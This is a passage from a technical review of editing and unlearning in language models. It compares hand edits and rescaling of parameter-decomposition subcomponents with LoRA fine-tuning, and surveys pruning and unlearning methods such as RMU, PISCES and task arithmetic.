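The edit needs the minus sign in front of α to promote "o", because V·x is negative when this subcomponent responds to an emoticon. If V·x is −2 and α is 3, for example, the subcomponent writes (−2) × (−3) = 6 units in the direction of u_o. The sign of V is arbitrary, since (−U)(−V)ᵀ is the same matrix as UVᵀ and the decomposition could have produced either version. An editor therefore has to check the sign of V·x on real text, because the wrong sign in the edit would make the model less likely to predict "o".

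Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects using the KL divergence between the original and edited models on two sets of tokens. The first set is the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after each token where the subcomponent is causally important, over 50 held-out examples. This should catch damage to computations closely related to the edited one. The second set is all tokens where the subcomponent is not causally important, sampled from the whole dataset.

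The model passes information only forwards, so what happens at the emoticon can't affect the 20 tokens before it in the 40-token window. Any divergence in those tokens means that the subcomponent also responds to other text. The 20 tokens after the emoticon can change for that reason too, but they can also change because attention in layer 3 reads from the edited position.

Neither measure shows how well the subcomponent identifies emoticons. Bushnaq and colleagues measured success as the average probability of "o" on tokens where the subcomponent is active. The score therefore doesn't fall when the subcomponent misses an emoticon, and it can rise when the subcomponent activates on an ordinary colon.

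### The comparison with LoRA

As a baseline, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRAs on the same matrix. Each training example was a token where 2.mlp.down:2359 is causally important, plus the 20 tokens on either side. The LoRA was trained to predict "o" after the central token and to keep its predictions on the other tokens close to the original model's. They varied the weight on the second objective, and α for the hand edit, to compare how much damage each method did at a given probability of "o".

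LoRAs trained on 10 examples did better than the hand edit on the surrounding tokens, which they were trained for, but worse on the whole dataset. LoRAs trained on 947 examples did better on both.

The result was probably split because 10 examples include only 400 surrounding tokens, too few to represent everything the LoRA should leave unchanged, while 947 examples include nearly 38,000. The hand edit used no examples, but its read direction came from a decomposition that VPD had trained on a large amount of general text. Goodfire advertises the edit as needing no training, which is true only if the decomposition's training isn't counted.

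The baseline could also have been stronger. The LoRAs learned to preserve other predictions only from text near emoticons. Adding a penalty for changing predictions on random passages of the Pile would have been easy, and the LoRAs might then have matched the hand edit on the global measure even with 10 emoticons. So the one comparison in which the hand edit did better is not strong evidence for editing by hand.

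However, this was the first editing technique Bushnaq and colleagues tried, and they expect that better ones exist. Layer 3 still processes the new vector before it reaches the unembedding, which may have unintended effects. They suggest looking for a write direction that disturbs layer 3 as little as possible while still pointing strongly towards "o" at the end. The edit also left the other five emoticon subcomponents unchanged. These presumably still promote the usual completions, so α has to be large enough to outweigh them. A large α also magnifies every weak match between V and unrelated text.

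They also call the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them, and many behaviours won't separate so neatly. The closing bracket in "< u , v >", for instance, involved 158 subcomponents. The experiment shows that a hand edit can work when the decomposition has isolated a behaviour well, but not how often that happens.

### Exchanging "np" and "pd"

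The emoticon edit discards the subcomponent's own write direction, so it tests only whether VPD found the right trigger. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested both vectors, using the 12-layer model and the targeted decomposition (tPD) with which they had erased "np" and "pd". They swapped the write directions of a numpy-specific subcomponent and a pandas-specific one to try to make the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np".

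They selected two pairs. One is in the attention value matrix of block 9 and copies information from the library's name to the next token, "as". The other is in the second MLP matrix of the same block.

An exchange also has to correct for strength. Suppose the numpy subcomponent has a match of a = 4 on the numpy prompt, and the pandas subcomponent has a match of b = 2 on the pandas prompt. The model normally receives 2U_pd before it outputs "pd". If the numpy subcomponent took over U_pd without scaling, it would write 4U_pd, twice the normal amount. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore scaled the exchanged vectors by the ratio of the two matches and left both read directions unchanged. The numpy subcomponent becomes (b/a)U_pd V_npᵀ, which writes 2U_pd on its own prompt, and the pandas subcomponent becomes (a/b)U_np V_pdᵀ.

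The edited models made the swapped completions as predicted, including when the import lines appeared in natural code. On most tokens of the Pile, the KL divergence from the original model stayed below 0.1. These included tokens where the original model predicts "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons, so the edit changed the association between library and abbreviation without changing how the model otherwise uses the abbreviations.

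A limit of 0.1 is looser than the 0.01 reported for erasing the completions. It would allow an even split between two tokens to shift to about 29% and 71%, which is noticeable. Many tokens may have changed far less, but "most tokens" also allows for a minority that changed more.

Vigouroux and Sharkey argue that the swap is a stricter test of mechanistic faithfulness than ablation, because the decomposition is never optimised for it. Training includes ablations, so it is less surprising that removing subcomponents afterwards works well. But training never joins the read direction of one subcomponent to the write direction of another. For the swap to work, V_np has to detect numpy even when attached to a different output, and later layers have to respond to U_pd as a signal for "pd" even on a numpy prompt. If U_np worked only in combination with some other numpy-specific signal, deleting the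 subcomponent would still erase "np", but moving U_np to the pandas prompt would not produce it.

The test was made easier by using paired prompts that differ by a single word, so the rest of the network is in nearly the state it would normally be in when it receives the borrowed vector. Moving a write direction between unrelated contexts would be a harder test. Two pairs is also a very small sample, although Vigouroux and Sharkey chose them in advance and tried no others.

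Hand edits may also work better in some matrices than in others because a decomposition can get the connections between parts right but the exact vectors slightly wrong. If one part writes in a rotated direction and the next part reads in that same direction, the output is still correct, but an edit that changes only one of them could expose the error. Adversarial training should prevent this, since it mixes original and decomposed matrices, but Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently saw signs of it in the matrices that control where attention goes. They suspect that it also affects the write directions of the first MLP matrix and the read directions of the second. The emoticon edit relied on one of these read directions.

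### When an interpretable edit is worth having

Even if fine-tuning gives better results, Bushnaq and colleagues think editing by hand might make sense when correctly labelled data for training a LoRA is hard to obtain, or when people need to understand the edit.

Their own experiment only weakly supports the argument from scarce data, because they used the subcomponent to find the LoRA's training examples. Anyone who has a suitable subcomponent can run the model over a large body of text, collect the places where the subcomponent matters, and fine-tune on those. A behaviour too rare for this might also be too rare for a full decomposition to find. The numpy experiment is better evidence, because tPD needed only two target prompts along with ordinary text. But Vigouroux and Sharkey didn't compare the swap with fine-tuning, so a LoRA might have done as well with the same two prompts.

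The need to inspect the change seems to me the better argument in principle, but it must be stated without overselling it.

 

A reviewer can describe the emoticon edit in one sentence: where the model once recognised the start of an emoticon, it now writes "o". The reviewer can also read the texts that activate the read direction before anyone changes the model. This kind of review matters most when tests can't cover every input the model will receive. It doesn't replace testing, because the label only summarises examples and may leave something out.

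An ordinary LoRA is harder to read, even though it is also a sum of rank-one matrices. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) explains that its individual directions are not uniquely determined. With two write directions b₁ and b₂ and two read directions a₁ and a₂,

b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ = ½(b₁ + b₂)(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ + ½(b₁ − b₂)(a₁ − a₂)ᵀ

Both sides are the same update, but they suggest different accounts of what it responds to. A rank-one LoRA avoids this problem because its two directions are fixed apart from scale and sign. However, a single direction has to represent everything the fine-tuning taught, and its activations mix meanings about as much as those of ordinary MLP neurons. A subcomponent's advantage therefore comes from training that has pushed it towards a single function, which people can study before they edit, rather than from having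 rank one.

Language models that edit raw weights directly may also compete with human editors. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), such models match LoRA on the same examples. However, they cannot yet patch language models in the *WeightBench* tests (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026).

Hand editing also requires someone to know which vector to write. The unembedding provides the vector for a single token such as "o", and another subcomponent provided it for "pd". There is no obvious vector for a more complicated response, such as explaining why a request is dangerous.

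Bushnaq and colleagues propose a hybrid that could help with this: a LoRA whose read or write directions must come from chosen subcomponents. In the emoticon case, one could fix V and train the write direction. Training could then take layer 3 into account, while the edit would still act only where V·x is not zero. One could also include the read directions of all six emoticon subcomponents, so that training could combine them into a more accurate trigger. They have not reported testing this. The hybrid would also be less clear than the hand edit, since a reviewer would know in advance when the learned part acts but would have to work out what it writes. If the write directions were fixed and the read directions trained, the reviewer would instead have to work out when it acts.

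## Does rescaling components remove a capability more precisely than fine-tuning?

If training keeps both directions of a subcomponent fixed, it can still adjust the subcomponent's strength. Multiplying the subcomponent by a number m changes its weight matrix to

W′ = W + (m − 1)UVᵀ

Rescaling multiplies a subcomponent by a factor m. Setting m to 1 leaves the subcomponent unchanged, 0 removes it, and a value above 1 amplifies it. A negative value reverses its effect on the output whenever it activates.

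In June 2026, Lucius Bushnaq rescaled components of the 67-million-parameter model from the VPD paper to destroy its ability in German, and compared the results with LoRA fine-tuning. The experiment was a hackathon project at Goodfire, run by AI agents under the direction of Bushnaq, who describes it as exploratory.

### The objective and the success mark

Bushnaq chose German because it seemed to be the model's best language after English. The training objective raised cross-entropy on German text up to a ceiling and penalised KL divergence from the original model on English text. Both texts came from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. The amount of German ranged from 2 to 2,048 tokens, while the amount of English was unlimited. Each setting had nine runs, with different random seeds and blocks of German, and each run continued until the loss levelled off.

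The competing LoRAs had the same objective and budgets. They covered all 24 matrices that VPD had decomposed, with about 55,000 trainable parameters at rank 1 and 221,000 at rank 4. For every method and budget, Bushnaq used separate development text to pick the training settings that damaged German most while keeping damage to English within a limit.

An edit succeeded if it raised cross-entropy on held-out German to about 10.83 nats, the value for uniform guessing over the vocabulary, and raised cross-entropy on English by less than 0.1 nats. The English text came from the Pile so that the test could detect damage to English outside parliamentary speeches.

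An edit that raises cross-entropy by the 0.1-nat limit would probably undo more than half of the model's training, measured by computation. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the model's cross-entropy on general text rises from 2.71 to 2.84 when they run the decomposed model under random masks. The original model had reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training computation.

### Sixteen multipliers, then one

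An automatic ranking picked out 16 subcomponents related to German, 11 of them in the last layer. When German text was scarce, training one multiplier for each reduced the model's performance on German to chance with less damage to English than the rank-1 LoRA caused. With more German text, the LoRA caught up and eventually did better, which is unsurprising because it had over 3,000 times as many trainable parameters.

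Bushnaq then read the subcomponents' automatically written labels. Thirteen of them described foreign or non-English text in general, and another listed German alongside Swedish and Finnish. Only one label mentioned German alone. It belonged to subcomponent 513 in the value matrix of layer 3, which helps determine what information attention copies from one token to another. Bushnaq dropped the other 15 subcomponents and trained a single multiplier for this one.

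This one-number edit met the success mark with about 4 German tokens, whereas LoRAs of both ranks needed 32.

Training made m negative in some runs and very large in others. The negative values did less harm to English. Bushnaq suggests that suppressing German where it occurs should have fewer side effects than amplifying a German signal until something stops working. A very large m also magnifies weak matches with unrelated text, as a large α does in the emoticon edit.

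VPD's training never inverts or amplifies a subcomponent, so this edit, like the np/pd swap, is a stricter test than ablation. The edit did little damage to English, which is good evidence that VPD isolated something real.

### French, Spanish and Italian

Bushnaq wanted to remove German and keep everything else, but mistakenly told the agent to preserve English. The agent therefore collected only English text for the penalty, so the objective did not protect French, Spanish, Italian or code. The table shows what happened to them with the largest German budget, 2,048 tokens.

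| What training could change | Trainable numbers | Damage outside German |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers of 16 subcomponents | 16 | Often severe in French, Spanish and Italian |
| Multiplier of subcomponent 513 (inverting solution) | 1 | Significant only in Italian |
| Rank-1 LoRA on all 24 matrices | About 55,000 | Often severe in French, Spanish and Italian, sometimes also in Pile English |
| Rank-4 LoRA on all 24 matrices | About 221,000 | Less than at rank 1, but still substantial |
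| Rank-1 LoRA on the matrix containing subcomponent 513 | 1,536 | Large in French, Spanish and Italian, small in Pile English |

The model retained its performance on code after both the 16-multiplier edit and the rank-1 LoRA, although the English training text contained no code. Bushnaq guesses that the original model gives some probability to code even within English text, so the KL penalty may have indirectly protected that performance.

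The LoRA in the last row modifies the same value matrix as the single multiplier, to test whether the location of the edit explains its precision. This LoRA needed fewer German tokens than the other LoRAs but more than the multiplier, and it still badly damaged French and Spanish, so location alone doesn't explain the precision. The control doesn't show whether the multiplier was more precise because it acts on the right direction or because it has only one number to train. Training a multiplier on a different rank-one part of the same matrix would have tested this.

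The LoRAs would probably have spared French and Spanish if the penalty had included text in those languages, which is easy to add. The result therefore shows how the methods differ when someone forgets to protect an ability, not that LoRA is incapable of a precise edit. That difference matters for safety because nobody can list every ability that an edit should preserve.

The damage to Italian shows that the labels are not fully reliable. Bushnaq suspected that the label on subcomponent 513 was wrong and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to investigate. Claude confirmed that the subcomponent was not purely German, and a brief look at the text that activates it supported this. The labelling method had made errors before. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe two subcomponents in layer 1 whose labels omit that they tend to activate just after the first token of a sequence.

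Although the labels showed that most of the 16 subcomponents were too general, only a test on Italian exposed the error in the remaining label. Italian was an obvious language to test, but an editor working on a less familiar capability might not know which related abilities to check.

### What the four tokens leave out

The count of 4 tokens excludes the German text that VPD used to find the subcomponent and the examples used to label it. Bushnaq concedes that the comparison is, in a sense, cheating for this reason. VPD probably even trained on German from the same source as the test data in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023). That test data came from the European Parliament section of the Pile, and VPD trained on text from the Pile.

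Rescaling also saves little data in absolute terms. Thirty-two tokens are about a sentence or two, and few people who want to remove a capability will have less text than that. With a single multiplier, training on the German text only sets the direction and size of the change to one number, so someone could skip the training and try a few values by hand. A better argument for the method's efficiency is that one decomposition could be reused for many edits, which would spread the computation needed to produce it across them.

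It would also help to know whether multipliers work as well on parts that take less compute to find. *Transformer-Squared* (Sun, Cetin and Tang, 2025) uses singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix and trains one multiplier for each part. It reports better results than LoRA on a range of tasks. On the 24 matrices in the German experiment, this method would train 18,432 multipliers and need no learned decomposition. There is no particular reason why one singular direction should correspond to German, but Bushnaq did not test this.

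The small number of trained values is not itself evidence for the decomposition, because a few numbers can evidently change a large model's behaviour if it already has most of the ability. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers that control fixed, random combinations of singular directions, which nobody had interpreted. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of maths word problems from 76% to 91%, while training on example solutions raised it to only 83%. The German experiment supports VPD more because French and Spanish survived than because one number was enough.

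An ordinary neuron would be an even simpler comparison. Quirke and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to German in Pythia 70M, a model of about the same size that was also trained on the Pile. When they fixed the neuron at its average activation on English text, loss on German rose by just over 10%. That loss is still far from chance level, but they did not try inverting the neuron. Bushnaq's training made the multiplier negative, so deleting subcomponent 513 would probably not have reached chance level either. A fair test would train a multiplier on the neuron too.

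### Would a sparse autoencoder do as well?

A commenter on LessWrong asked whether a sparse autoencoder could have produced the same result. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Its training data also includes plenty of German, and researchers can label its features in much the same way. The commenter expected VPD to do better but wanted to know by how much.

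Bushnaq replied that this would be hard to test because an autoencoder's directions describe activations, not weights, so it's unclear what the equivalent edit would be. One could fix one vector of a rank-one LoRA to a feature direction, but the other vector would still have to be trained, and it contains far more than a single number. One also can't simply express the weight gradient in terms of the features, because there are more features than dimensions. Running the autoencoder inside the model during training would probably distort the gradients, since it has learned to reproduce only activations.

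Steering, the remaining method, adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs. Bushnaq, who had no experience with steering, expected that constantly steering the model away from German would disturb it slightly on every text.

There is a closer equivalent, though. Suppose d is a feature direction of length one in the inputs to a matrix W. Removing this direction from an input replaces x with x − (d·x)d, which has the same effect as changing the matrix to W − (Wd)dᵀ. The removed part is a rank-one matrix with read direction d and write direction Wd. Adding a multiplier gives

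W′ = W + (m − 1)(Wd)dᵀ

The original matrix supplies the second vector, so m is the only number to train. The edit has no effect when the input has no component along d, unlike adding a constant vector. It might be less precise than VPD's version, because Wd is the matrix's whole response to d, which VPD can split among several subcomponents.

Experiments on larger models suggest that such an edit could work. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) removed each language's top two features from the activations of models including Gemma 2 2B. This raised cross-entropy loss much more in that language than in others. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B using about 100 sentences per language. Removing the top two German features raised the loss substantially on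 German and had negligible effects on the other languages they tested.

Methods other than parameter decomposition can therefore also damage one language selectively. Autoencoders also have trouble with related languages. Deng and colleagues found that in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish, and that removing the French features harmed Spanish too. The ablation test by Wong and colleagues covered English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, no two of which are as close as French and Spanish.

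Steering can also be selective. Deng and colleagues used language features to determine when a steering vector acts, which gave them better control over the model's output language. To find out whether VPD is more precise, someone would have to run both methods on the same model and languages, with a comparable number of trainable values.

### Is the German gone?

The edited model could have a cross-entropy of 10.83 nats without guessing evenly, because cross-entropy is an average. A model that scored 1 nat on half the tokens and 20.66 on the other half would have the same result. Inverting a German signal could well make the model confidently wrong by pushing probability away from the right words, which would require the model to still recognise German.

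Loss can also be a poor guide to what a model can do in a language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that suppressing language-specific features in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B hardly changed accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test, even though such features affect how well the model predicts text. Bushnaq's model is barely coherent in any language and probably too weak for such a test, so cross-entropy loss was a reasonable choice.

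Quirke and colleagues found that neurons in later layers of Pythia 70M complete common German phrases only when the German neuron is active, although earlier in training the model could complete the same phrases without it. The German neuron had come to switch on knowledge stored elsewhere. If subcomponent 513 plays a similar role, inverting it would leave much of the model's German in the other weights.

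Bushnaq reports no relearning test. Anyone who has the decomposition can undo the edit completely by setting m back to 1. Someone without it would need to fine-tune the model, but that may not take long. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), bilingual models recovered a suppressed language almost at once unless the fine-tuning that suppressed it had run much longer.

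Rescaling also can't teach a model anything new, which doesn't matter for removing German but rules out edits that need a new response. Bushnaq has proposed, but not yet tried, a scheme for those edits. Much like the hybrid LoRA, it would let training change subcomponents only along the read and write directions of other subcomponents chosen by the editor.

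## How does pruning compare with fine-tuning as a way to unlearn in larger models?

The German experiment used a model with 67 million parameters. Nobody has yet used a full parameter decomposition to make a model with a billion or more parameters unlearn something. At that size, the evidence comes from methods that need less compute to choose which weights to remove. These methods are alternatives to the usual approach, which is to fine-tune the model until it no longer shows the unwanted ability.

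### Fine-tuning a model to forget

Most unlearning methods start with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set represents everything it should keep. Ordinary training moves the weights θ in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy L. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇L(forget set)

Here η is the step size. The method easily damages the rest of the model, partly because the model uses the same weights for other text and partly because cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training has no natural stopping point. The objective in the German experiment addressed the second problem by capping the loss.

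*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes some common repairs. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It treats the forget text as rejected answers, and its effect on the model weakens as the probability the model assigns to that text falls far below its original value.

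Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), scrambles the model's activations instead of training directly on its predictions. At one chosen layer, it minimises

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h is the activation vector of the model in training, h₀ is the original model's, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push and α weights the second goal. After successful training, the later layers receive much the same meaningless vector whatever someone asks about the unwanted topic. RMU doesn't need to find the weights that hold the knowledge, because it only has to stop the right signal from reaching them.

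### How to tell whether a model has forgotten

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts prepared them as a stand-in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing about the subject should score about 25%. Ideally, unlearning lowers a model's score to that level without changing its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in school and professional subjects.

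*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the WMDP benchmark in a typical way. The forget set consisted of the specialist papers and documents that come with WMDP, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. A new method that projects updates into a null space led to lower accuracy than RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU, for both Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B.

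Scores for forgetting and for retention can both mislead. A model might fail a multiple-choice test because the edit has broken its handling of the format, or it might pick a right answer that it couldn't have produced without the options. An average over MMLU's 57 subjects would barely change if the model lost harmless virology, which an edit against bioweapons knowledge is most likely to damage. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* therefore concentrated on MMLU topics close to the hazardous ones. Even perfect scores on both don't show whether the knowledge would come back after a little retraining.

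Researchers have mostly tested the weight-removal methods below on milder targets, such as programming, golf or invented authors, so the methods' scores can't be compared with RMU's on WMDP. The best comparisons come from the few cases in which the same researchers tested both weight removal and fine-tuning on the same target.

### Comparing use on unwanted and ordinary text

The simplest way to choose what to remove is to look for parts of the model that the forget set uses much more than the retain set does. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, did this with neurons. They gave each neuron the score

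importance on forget set / (importance on retain set + ε)

where importance is the neuron's average absolute activation and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores about 3. They deleted the top-scoring 2% of MLP neurons, recomputed the scores on the pruned model, and repeated this until no neurons were left. Recomputing helps because other parts of a model sometimes take over a job when the original part disappears.

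The main targets for unlearning were programming ability in general and Python in particular, in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, pruning had reduced accuracy on code by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from ordinary text.

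Pochinkov and Schoots also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. When pruning raised perplexity on code 64-fold, it doubled perplexity on general text. Cross-entropy therefore rose by 4.16 nats on code and 0.69 nats on general text, whereas the limit on English in the German experiment was a rise of 0.1 nats. The models and targets differ, and the general text still contained a little code, but neuron pruning looks much less selective than rescaling one well-chosen subcomponent.

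How selectively neurons can be pruned may depend on whether the model was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In the 1.3-billion-parameter versions of OPT and Galactica, which were trained with dropout, pruning MLP neurons was more selective than pruning units in the attention blocks. In Pythia-1.4B, which was trained without dropout, the two were about equally selective. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, although these model families differ in other ways too.

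Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, make a similar comparison for directions in a matrix's input instead of neurons. Let Σ⁺ be the sum of xxᵀ over all inputs x that the forget set produces at the matrix W, and let Σ⁻ be the same sum for the retain set. The part of W that they attribute to the forget set is

W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

where † marks a pseudoinverse, an inverse that ignores directions no input uses. The edited matrix is W − αW⁺, with α controlling the strength.

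The formula is easiest to understand when both sets of inputs vary along the same perpendicular directions. If the total squared size of the inputs along one direction is 9 for the forget set and 1 for the retain set, W⁺ contains 90% of what W does with that direction. If the two totals are equal, W⁺ contains half. With α = 1, the edit would therefore halve the matrix's response to directions that matter just as much for general text. Kwon and colleagues got better results by adjusting α for each matrix according to the size of W⁺ relative to W.

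Kwon and colleagues contrast their method with APD and SPD, whose parts are not unique. Their formula gives a single answer for any two datasets, but a different retain set would change that answer. The uniqueness comes from the formula and isn't evidence that the model's computation divides this way.

Both this method and neuron pruning measure how strongly text activates a part of the model, which can be a poor predictor of whether the output depends on that part.

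Kwon and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are fictional, a model trained only on the rest shows what perfect unlearning would look like.

| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Exact memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
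| RMU | 0.866 | 0.747 | 0.680 | 0.295 |
| NPO | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.095 |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO | 0.944 | 0.971 | 0.923 | 0.104 |
| AI Engram, adjusted α | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.028 |

Higher is better in the first three columns and lower is better in the last. AI Engram did best on forgetting but worse than both versions of NPO on utility and privacy. The privacy score measures how hard it is to tell that the model was trained on the deleted text. A model that had never seen the text would still guess some of its words correctly, so guessing unusually few could reveal the deletion. This may partly explain AI Engram's low privacy score.

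The method's main advantage is that it needs less computation. It ran in about two minutes without gradients, while the fine-tuning methods took tens of minutes and about 30 times as much computation. The statistics for each author or topic can also be reused, so someone who has collected them once can remove any combination of topics by subtraction.

### Removing a concept that people can recognise

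In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) choose what to erase by its meaning. Their method, PISCES, uses sparse autoencoders that other researchers trained on the MLP outputs of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' write vectors, each multiplied by the neuron's activation, so an autoencoder trained on the outputs can also decompose the write vectors.

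1. For each feature, PISCES computes which words its direction makes more or less likely, using the unembedding. It shortlists features whose strongest words mostly relate to the concept, and a person then checks the list.
2. It finds the neurons whose write vectors contain a lot of a chosen feature, meaning at least a fraction τ of the largest amount in any neuron of that layer.
3. In those write vectors, it replaces the feature's coefficient with a negative number, −μ times the largest amount, and rebuilds the vector.

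Suppose the largest coefficient is 5, τ is 0.5 and μ is 2. PISCES then edits every neuron with a coefficient of at least 2.5 and sets the coefficient to −10. Apart from errors in rebuilding the vectors, the edit changes neuron i's write vector vᵢ to

vᵢ − (mᵢ + μm̂)w

where w is the feature's direction, mᵢ is the old coefficient and m̂ is the largest one. Every edited neuron changes along the same direction w, so for each feature the total change to the matrix has rank one. Its write direction is w, and its read direction lists how much to subtract for each neuron. This is close in form to editing a subcomponent. However, the negative coefficient makes the neurons write against the concept, as the negative multiplier did for German, so PISCES does more than remove what was there.

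Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, guns and uranium, and compared PISCES with RMU and several other methods, including ELM, which trains a LoRA, and MEMIT, which edits individual facts in MLP weights. For each concept, they chose each method's settings from 100 combinations. The table shows accuracy after erasure as a percentage of the original model's.

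| Model | Method | Erased concept | Related topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 |

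The column for related topics is the most informative, because a model made to forget Harry Potter should still know The Lord of the Rings. On Llama, PISCES and ELM had similar MMLU scores, but ELM did much more damage to related topics. PISCES did better than RMU on Gemma, but on Llama the differences between them are far smaller than the margins of error. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later compared PISCES and RMU on open-ended questions about eight concepts. The two methods were about equally good at forgetting, with accuracy on the erased concepts of 6.5% for PISCES and 8.2% for RMU on Gemma, and 5.3% and 4.8% on Llama.

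PISCES depends heavily on the quality of its features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated how well the chosen features matched each concept, and found that concepts with better matches were erased more completely (the ratings had a correlation of −0.72 with remaining accuracy). Golf, baseball and Ireland had clear features and worked well, but uranium, the closest of the four to a real safety target, did not. Erasing concepts that needed many features also tended to lower MMLU scores more, probably because errors in rebuilding the vectors added up.

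### Removing what most text doesn't use

Merullo and colleagues chose the rank-one directions for their edit to OLMo-2 7B without specifying what the model should forget. They ranked the directions by the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change along a direction. The edit suppressed memorised text but also harmed arithmetic and recall of facts.

A model that has memorised a passage is very sensitive to changes along certain directions in its weights, so those directions have high curvature on that passage. Their average curvature over many texts is low if other texts don't use them. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on a single memorised passage and zero on 9,999 other texts, while a second has a curvature of 1 on all 10,000. The averages are 0.01 and 1, so the direction used only for the memorised passage ranks far below the one in general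 use.

Computing all the curvatures exactly would be far too expensive, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each matrix, they collected the activations a that enter it and the gradients g at its output over about 20 million tokens, and averaged the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ. The eigenvectors of these two averages supply the read directions vⱼ and write directions uᵢ. Every pair of them gives a rank-one matrix uᵢvⱼᵀ, and the estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. The original matrix is exactly

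W = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ

The edit keeps the highest-curvature pairs that together account for 60% of total curvature and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero.

Merullo and colleagues compared the curvature edit with BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask over individual MLP weights to raise the loss on known memorised passages and keep it low on other text. The model still recited 3.4% of held-out memorised passages from its training data exactly after the curvature edit, and 6.0% after BalancedSubnet. On famous historical quotes, a type of text BalancedSubnet hadn't trained on, it recited 16.1% after the curvature edit and 60.0% after BalancedSubnet. The BalancedSubnet model also wrote mostly nonsense when given memorised text, and occasionally did so on other text.

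The curvature edit needs no forget set to rank the directions, although Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to decide which layers to edit. This makes it useful for removing memorised text that nobody has listed, but it can't target a single subject. It also raised perplexity on general text considerably, from 19.0 to 22.8 (0.18 nats of cross-entropy), though BalancedSubnet raised it slightly more.

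Curvature may not be necessary. On the 7B model, deleting the smallest parts of an ordinary singular value decomposition, which requires no text, worked about as well as the curvature method. The curvature method had a clearer advantage on the 1B model, where 27.7% of quotes survived, compared with 39.6% for singular value decomposition.

### Subtracting what fine-tuning adds

Task arithmetic approaches the problem from the other side. It first makes the model worse by fine-tuning a copy on the unwanted material. The change in the weights is the task vector, and subtracting it should move the model in the opposite direction:

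θ′ = θ − λ(θ_tuned − θ_original)

The scale λ controls the strength. The weights θ can come from the original model or from a later version that has also learned other things.

Fine-tuning on toxic comments also teaches a model how comments look in general, so subtracting the resulting weight change (the task vector) can also harm its general language ability. In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) found that subtracting the task vector from OPT-1.3B reduced the share of toxic responses from 15.5% to 1.0% but raised perplexity from 12.5 to 16.6. Their method first fine-tunes the model on harmless comments. It then expresses the toxic task vector in terms of the singular directions of the resulting weights and subtracts only the large changes. This left no toxic responses in the test and a perplexity of 12.6. Without the filtering step, the figures were 1.0% and 12.7, so most of the improvement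 in perplexity came from training on harmless comments rather than from selecting directions.

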